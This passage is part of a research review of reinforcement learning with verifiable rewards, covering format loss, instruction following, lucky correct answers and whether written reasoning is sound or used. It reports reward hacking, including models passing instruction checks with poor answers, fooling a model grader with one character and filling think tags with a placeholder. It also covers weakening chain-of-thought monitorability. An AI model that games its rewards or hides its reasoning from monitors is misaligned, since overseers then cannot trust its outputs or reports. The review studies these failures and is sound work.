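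Accuracy among the remaining answers rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but there were only about 35 of them. On a smaller test set, it fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five. The experiment therefore shows how length can destroy formatting, but it doesn't show that the model's answers improved. Sahoo and Shenk also note that the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing it with a higher length limit would distinguish this explanation from truncation.

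A reward for correct answers tends to discourage truncation, because a response cut off before its answer usually gets no reward. *PAEC* (2026), which proposes a training method for RLVR, reports that about a tenth of responses hit the 3,072-token limit at the start of training and this share did not rise later. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of environments for reinforcement learning, training reduced the share of responses truncated at a limit of about 32,000 tokens from 22.6% to 6.5%, and the average response became shorter. Truncation is more of a risk when the reward favors longer responses, or when a product allows far fewer tokens than the model had in training.

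### Instructions that the reward never checks

Users also ask for things that a mathematics reward doesn't measure, such as a response without commas or one that ends with a set phrase. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether models follow such instructions while solving mathematics problems. Each of its 420 prompts has one to three instructions that a program can check. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the prompts.

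Fu and colleagues also trained four base models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In a second version of the training, they added a reward of 0.1 for using thinking tags. Each cell below gives results before training, after training without the tag reward, and after training with it.

| Starting model | Prompts with every instruction followed | Average mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
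| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% → 9.5%; 11.0% | 1.2% → 14.6%; 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% → 10.5%; 14.5% | 13.6% → 28.4%; 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% → 8.3%; 7.6% | 18.9% → 24.9%; 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% → 7.9%; 7.9% | 20.7% → 32.6%; 32.7% |

Ordinary training improved accuracy in mathematics and reduced instruction following in all four models. The drop was large only in Qwen2.5-7B, at 23 of 420 prompts. In the other three it was 2, 4 and 8 prompts, which could easily be chance. These base models also followed few instructions before this training, so their scores could not fall far.

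Longer reasoning may be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5B distilled DeepSeek model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the model followed every instruction on 19.0% of prompts and averaged 28.7% on mathematics. With about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. The researchers suggest that long reasoning puts the final answer further from the instruction, making the instruction easier to overlook.

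Results on IFEval, which covers more general requests, are mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, and its IFEval score fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, fell only from 69.3% to 68.1% after training on the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics solutions lowered the two models' scores much further, to 22.0% and 23.9%.

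In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B-Base's average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points after reinforcement learning on mathematics. However, the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The average also rose and the share also fell on a second benchmark and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although each model had only one training run.

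These two changes are compatible because the model succeeded on all 32 attempts or on none of them for more prompts than before. We would expect this if the model's habits had become more fixed, because the same habit would then meet or miss a given request on nearly every attempt. This also makes later training on instructions harder, since a prompt on which every attempt fails gives GRPO no training signal.

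Reasoning can either improve or reduce compliance with instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 instructions that go against common training conventions, such as a request for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. On the English formatting instructions, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 57.9% and the non-thinking version 21.7%. The benchmark's developers attribute the failures to conventions learned in supervised fine-tuning, and suggest that thinking can help a model override them. The two versions also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which tested 15 models, found that explicit reasoning can reduce compliance with ordinary instructions.

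Models have even more trouble following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models would reason in a particular language, format or length when instructed to, and no open model complied in more than 25% of its reasoning traces.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction, which Fu and colleagues did at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction on 59.3% of MathIF prompts, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the share of individual instructions followed rose by less than a point, while accuracy fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. The reminder also prolonged the reasoning by adding the word "Wait", which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

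Developers can also reward compliance directly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) did this with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their IFEval scores rose from a range of 61.7–81.1% to 74.5–92.2%. But a model can satisfy a program's checks without giving a useful answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that released models trained this way complied more often but wrote worse responses. To preserve quality, Yoon's team added a bonus based on how probable the response is. Models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained with the bonus beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks.

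Training a model on mathematics and instructions in sequence may improve one skill but weaken the other. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then on instructions, its mathematics accuracy fell sharply. A strong penalty for drifting from the earlier model prevented most of this loss but gave the smallest gains in instruction following.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes training on lightly corrected reasoning traces. A reward for compliance would penalise a whole trace for one local mistake, whereas an edit identifies the part to change. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines a reasoning model's weights with those of an instruction-tuned model without retraining, while preserving the reasoning model's thinking format.

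A possible remedy would be to vary the requested answer marker during training and reward only the one in the current prompt. A model that always used a box would then lose reward whenever the prompt asked for a different marker. The crossed experiment used a single marker in each training run, so it did not test this remedy.

### What to log during training

Developers can detect displacement by measuring the format rate under the trained request and at least one other, both in the untrained model and at every saved checkpoint. Without the starting rate, it is hard to know how much of a problem training caused. For instance, the box-trained Qwen model's 48.6% on MATH-500 is 14.8 points below the untrained model's 63.4%, a smaller drop than the final rate alone might suggest.

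The log should also include the share of responses that reach the token limit, the marker that the model used when it ignored the request, and whether the marked value agrees with any other answer in the response. Together, these can suggest a cause:

| Change since the untrained model | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The trained format holds, but the model also uses it when asked for another | One format has displaced another |
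| Both format rates fall, with little truncation | The reward does not maintain format |
| Both format rates fall as truncation rises | Responses are too long for the limit |
| Format rates hold, but marked values increasingly disagree with other stated answers | The model has learned the marker with too narrow a range of values |

A small test set is enough for this monitoring. With 300 questions, a format rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect the drops of 35 points or more in the crossed experiment. The questions should include types of answers that are missing from the training data, such as fractions and negative numbers, because the 67 mismatched values appeared only when a model trained on whole-number answers was tested on MATH-500. Developers also need to repeat the check for every training run, since format rates can vary widely between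 seeds.

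## What a correct answer says about the reasoning

Suppose a model answers the question about the baker, who fills 3 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 6, by writing "3 × 6 = 18" and then `\boxed{18}`. The format and the committed answer are both correct, but the model multiplied the number of trays by the number of rolls sold and got 18 only by luck.

People may take a right answer as evidence for at least four claims about the reasoning. Each claim can fail in a response that gives 18:

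| Claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The written steps are valid | The model writes "3 × 6 = 18" |
| The steps are enough for a reader to reach the answer | The model writes only "Find the total and subtract the rolls sold" |
| The model used the steps | The model had settled on 18 before it wrote any working |
| The skill transfers | The model fails when the baker fills 30 trays |

### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

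Suppose a model answers questions with four options. In 40% of its responses, the reasoning is sound and always leads to the right option. In the other 60%, the reasoning is flawed, and the model picks the right option only by chance, a quarter of the time. These chance successes make up 15% of all responses, so accuracy is 55%, and 27% of the right answers (15 out of 55) come from flawed reasoning.

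With ten options, accuracy would be 46%, and 13% of right answers would come from flawed reasoning. With two options, those figures would be 70% and 43%. Accuracy can also rise even if the model reasons soundly no more often. If it learns to rule out one implausible option out of four and guesses among the other three, its accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, and a third of its right answers are lucky guesses.

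Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the probability of earning a reward in the same way:

P(reward) = P(right | sound) × P(sound) + P(right | flawed) × P(flawed)

In the example, this is 1 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.55. The second product, 0.15, is the spurious reward, which reinforces flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning can also go unrewarded, which the researchers attribute to formatting errors and failures to follow instructions.

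They then model how often flawed reasoning ends in the right answer:

P(right | flawed) = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for another reason, such as the other options being obviously wrong. The example assumed pure guessing (λ = 1). If λ and s are both 0.5, flawed reasoning reaches the right answer 37.5% of the time, accuracy rises to 62.5%, and 36% of right answers come from flawed reasoning.

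To test the effect of s, the researchers cut questions from MMLU-Pro down to two options and trained models on them with GRPO. In one version, the wrong option was one the model rarely chose. In the other, it was the model's most common mistake. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 39.9% after training with the rarely chosen wrong options and 47.0% after training with the common mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.4% and 53.2%, respectively. Random guessing would earn the reward half the time in both versions, so the number of options can't explain the difference. The experiment measured accuracy, not the soundness of the reasoning, so it supports the account of spurious rewards only indirectly.

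### Counting only sound solutions

Answers to open-ended questions are harder to guess, but a model can still get one right when its errors cancel. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. In a problem from the 2024 AIME, each corner of an octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. For two, three and four blue corners, the model counted 20, 40 and 46 colorings that work. The true counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model got the right answer from three wrong counts. It may also have seen the answer in its training data.

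Lucky answers matter most when evaluators give a model many attempts. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. As K grows, Qwen2.5-32B tends to catch up on pass@K with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Some researchers have concluded that RLVR only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

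Wen and colleagues replaced Pass@K with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are both correct. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. Four have the right answer, and only one of those four also has sound reasoning. If we draw 4 of the 16 attempts at random, the chance of including a right answer is 73%, but the chance of including a right answer with sound reasoning is 25%.

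They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model had a clearly higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on the 2025 test, which was too recent to be in the base model's training data. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and a set of AMC problems, because the base model could solve most of them with sound reasoning within a few attempts.

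Why would a reward that ignores the reasoning improve it? Wen and colleagues offer a proof. Let p be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same probability for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, GRPO gives these average advantages:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

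As long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning (α > β), the average is positive for sound reasoning and negative for flawed reasoning. In the four-option example, the averages are +0.90 and −0.60.

But the average for flawed reasoning covers very different cases. Each lucky guess in the example also gets +0.90, and some kinds of flawed reasoning can reach the right answer most of the time. Suppose that 40% of rollouts are sound and always right, 20% use an invalid shortcut that works 80% of the time, and 40% guess among four options. Flawed reasoning as a whole succeeds 43% of the time, so the proof's condition holds. But the group's mean reward is 0.66, so the shortcut gets an average advantage of about +0.30. Training would make both sound reasoning and the shortcut more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when their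 condition fails, but in this example it can do so even though the condition holds.

### How far to trust the judge of the reasoning

The results on the AIME depend on how Wen and colleagues decided which reasoning was sound. There were too many long solutions for people to read, so they used an 8B reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each one three times. They instructed it to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, then give a verdict of yes or no. They report separate results for counting a solution as sound if it passed at least once, in a majority of the judgments, or every time. The trained model scored well even when solutions had to pass all three times.

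Repeating the judgment reduces random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the judge had an independent 20% chance of accepting a flawed solution each time, fewer than 1% of flawed solutions would pass three times. If it instead always overlooked the same kind of error in 20% of flawed solutions, that 20% would still pass all three times.

The researchers also checked some verdicts by hand, concentrating on difficult problems where the base model had reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. This is a good test of whether the judge was right to reject those solutions, but a weaker one of whether it missed errors in the trained model's solutions. Because the judge counted missing steps as errors, a model could also score higher partly by writing out more of its working.

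Even by this measure, right answers often came with flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all of the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning. These results support the claim that RLVR can improve reasoning, but they also show that accuracy overstates how good the reasoning has become.

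### Looking for change inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach a less favorable conclusion about a much smaller model. They examined 13 checkpoints from the RLVR training of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, between steps 200 and 2,600. The model's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128.

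They then planted arithmetic errors in solutions the model had got right, for example by adding 3 to a number in an early step. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random case with an error above a random case without one, so 0.5 is chance. When the error was an added 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Scores for two other kinds of error were similarly flat.

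The same method did find a change at the final answer. A probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 when it used the activity at the answer token, but it did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changes what the model outputs but not how it represents errors in its reasoning.

However, the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of RLVR. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, most of the internal change happened in the first 50 steps, so a study that starts at step 200 could miss it. The probes also measure only how detectable a planted mistake is, and a model might plan its solutions better or make fewer mistakes without any change in that. The study gives reason to doubt that the later stages of this training improved error detection, but it doesn't show whether RLVR improved the model's reasoning in general.

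### Grading whole proofs

Developers can reward the reasoning directly instead of inferring its quality from the answer. They have to do this for problems that ask for a proof, because the problem already states the conclusion and there is no final answer to match.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, is an example. Its developers trained one model to grade proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one that was fundamentally flawed. Because a grader could be rewarded for the right grade even if it invented the faults it listed, the developers also checked whether those faults were in the proof. They then used the grader to reward a second model for writing proofs. This model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received more reward for reporting an error than for wrongly rating a proof as correct. With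 a lot of computation per problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

In a graded proof, "3 × 6 = 18" would get no credit. But the grader is a language model, and the 7B model in the experiments by Huang and colleagues learned to fool such a grader with a single character. Formal proofs avoid this risk because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically, though someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

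Grading a proof tests whether the steps are valid and complete, but not whether the model found the result by following them. This may not matter to a mathematician who only wants a correct proof, but it matters to someone who reads the reasoning to find out why a model gave its answer.

### Whether the model used its reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer at once. Let T be the number of tokens in the full reasoning, and let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after seeing the question and the first k tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

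CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the eventual answer and any other answer. If the logarithms are to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no possible outcome in common.

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of giving its eventual answer until halfway through the reasoning, and is certain from then on. The divergence is about 0.55 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the model is instead already 90% sure of its answer before it starts to write, CIR can't be much above 0.05.

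CIR can be low even when the model needed part of its reasoning. For example, if the model becomes certain after the first tenth of the text and then repeats itself, CIR is about 0.05. A high CIR does not show that the steps are valid, since a model can depend entirely on "3 × 6 = 18".

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to follow without the question. A program removes the final answer from the text, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, follows the remaining steps to an answer. It does this once with the question and once without it:

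SR = 1 if the two answers agree, and 0 otherwise

GPT-4o-mini should get 18 from "3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 6 =" with or without the question. It could get 18 from "Find the total and subtract the rolls sold" only if it also had the question, because that text contains no numbers.

SR can be 1 even if some necessary steps are missing or wrong, as with "3 × 6 =". The formula compares GPT-4o-mini's two answers with each other, not with the right answer. As written, it would give 1 even if GPT-4o-mini found no answer both times. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. The choice of reader seems to matter little, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated almost perfectly with those from GPT-4o-mini.

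### Forty tasks with an answer-only reward

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. They trained a separate model for each task on 20,000 examples, with 8 rollouts per prompt. The reward depended only on the answer.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, where the model could usually have given the same answer without most of its reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. If the model's reasoning on a task was clear and useful before training, it tended to be so afterward, which suggests that the reward mostly built on habits the model already had.

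In a task that involves rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. By the end of training on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt, between its think tags. This response would pass a format check like the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero's format reward, so someone has to read the text between the tags to learn whether it contains any reasoning.

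If a model doesn't need its reasoning on some tasks, it should learn them just as well without any. Yu and colleagues tested this by training other models to answer without reasoning first. Compared with these, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 points less accurate on the tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, but 18 points more accurate on the remaining tasks. This is good evidence that the two measures together identify tasks where written reasoning helps.

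In contrast, the same training on the hardest level of MATH problems raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Some of the accuracy gain may come from better formatting, since small Qwen2.5 models often leave out answer tags before training, but that would not explain why the reasoning became more important to the answer.

The mathematics result helps reconcile this study with that of Wen and colleagues. They found sounder reasoning in a 32B model on competition problems, which few models of that generation could solve without writing out their working. The 3B model's declines were on tasks it could often learn to answer directly. An answer-only reward seems to improve written reasoning when the model needs it to get the answer, and otherwise does little to preserve it. The two studies also measured different properties, and neither tested the same responses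 for both the validity of the reasoning and the model's use of it.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained the model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers, and then applied the usual answer-only reward. At the end of training, the averages were roughly:

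| Worked solutions used | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of solutions. The model could apparently use written reasoning on these tasks all along, but it rarely produced reasoning good enough for the reward to reinforce.

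The other remedy, which needs no worked solutions, adds either CIR or SR to the reward for the answer. With a weight of 1, the added reward raised CIR and SR without reducing final accuracy, and rewarding one measure generally improved the other. It did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model began near zero.

This is an additive reward, so it has the same weaknesses as an additive format reward. A model could also raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, since the reader would then no longer need the question. Yu and colleagues checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question as well, and SR still improved.

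### Reasoning that never appears on the page

Without writing out its reasoning, a frontier model may be able to solve much harder problems than a 3B model can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

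One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's tests without any written working. The problems were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most.

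The test measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. It doesn't show whether the model ignores the reasoning it does write, but it weakens the common argument that the written steps can be trusted because the problem was too hard to solve without them. If the pattern in the ReasoningGym tasks also holds for larger models, rewarding only the answer could leave the written reasoning vague or unused even on quite difficult problems.

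Reinforcement learning is probably not the main cause of this growing ability to reason without writing the steps down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the improvement to some changes in model architecture and to base models that predict text more accurately. The study found that reinforcement learning can instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

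### Whether the skill transfers

Sound reasoning on one set of questions does not guarantee success on another, and even changing the number of answer options can reduce accuracy. Guo, Ge and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice versions of MMLU-Pro with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options and tested each model on all five. After adjusting for the difficulty of each test, models did best when the number of options matched their training and worse as the mismatch grew. On the ten-option test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58.6% after training with ten options and 52.4% after training with two.

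Part of this loss was easy to recover. When the Llama model itself wrote eight more wrong options for each two-option training question, its score rose to 56.1%. The same method raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score from 46.7% to 50.7%, slightly above the 50.1% it reached with the original ten options. Some of the apparent lack of knowledge therefore came from the layout of the training questions.

The improvement in Wen and colleagues' 32B model did not carry over to Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems. The researchers suggest that the subject was unfamiliar and that the answers took a different form, since all the training problems had whole-number answers. A model that can't do the physics needs to learn it, whereas a model that solves the problem but then forces the result into a whole number has a format problem, like the 7B model that wrote 69 for 6 + 9i. To tell which explanation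 applies, an evaluator would have to compare the committed answers with the values that the checker extracted.
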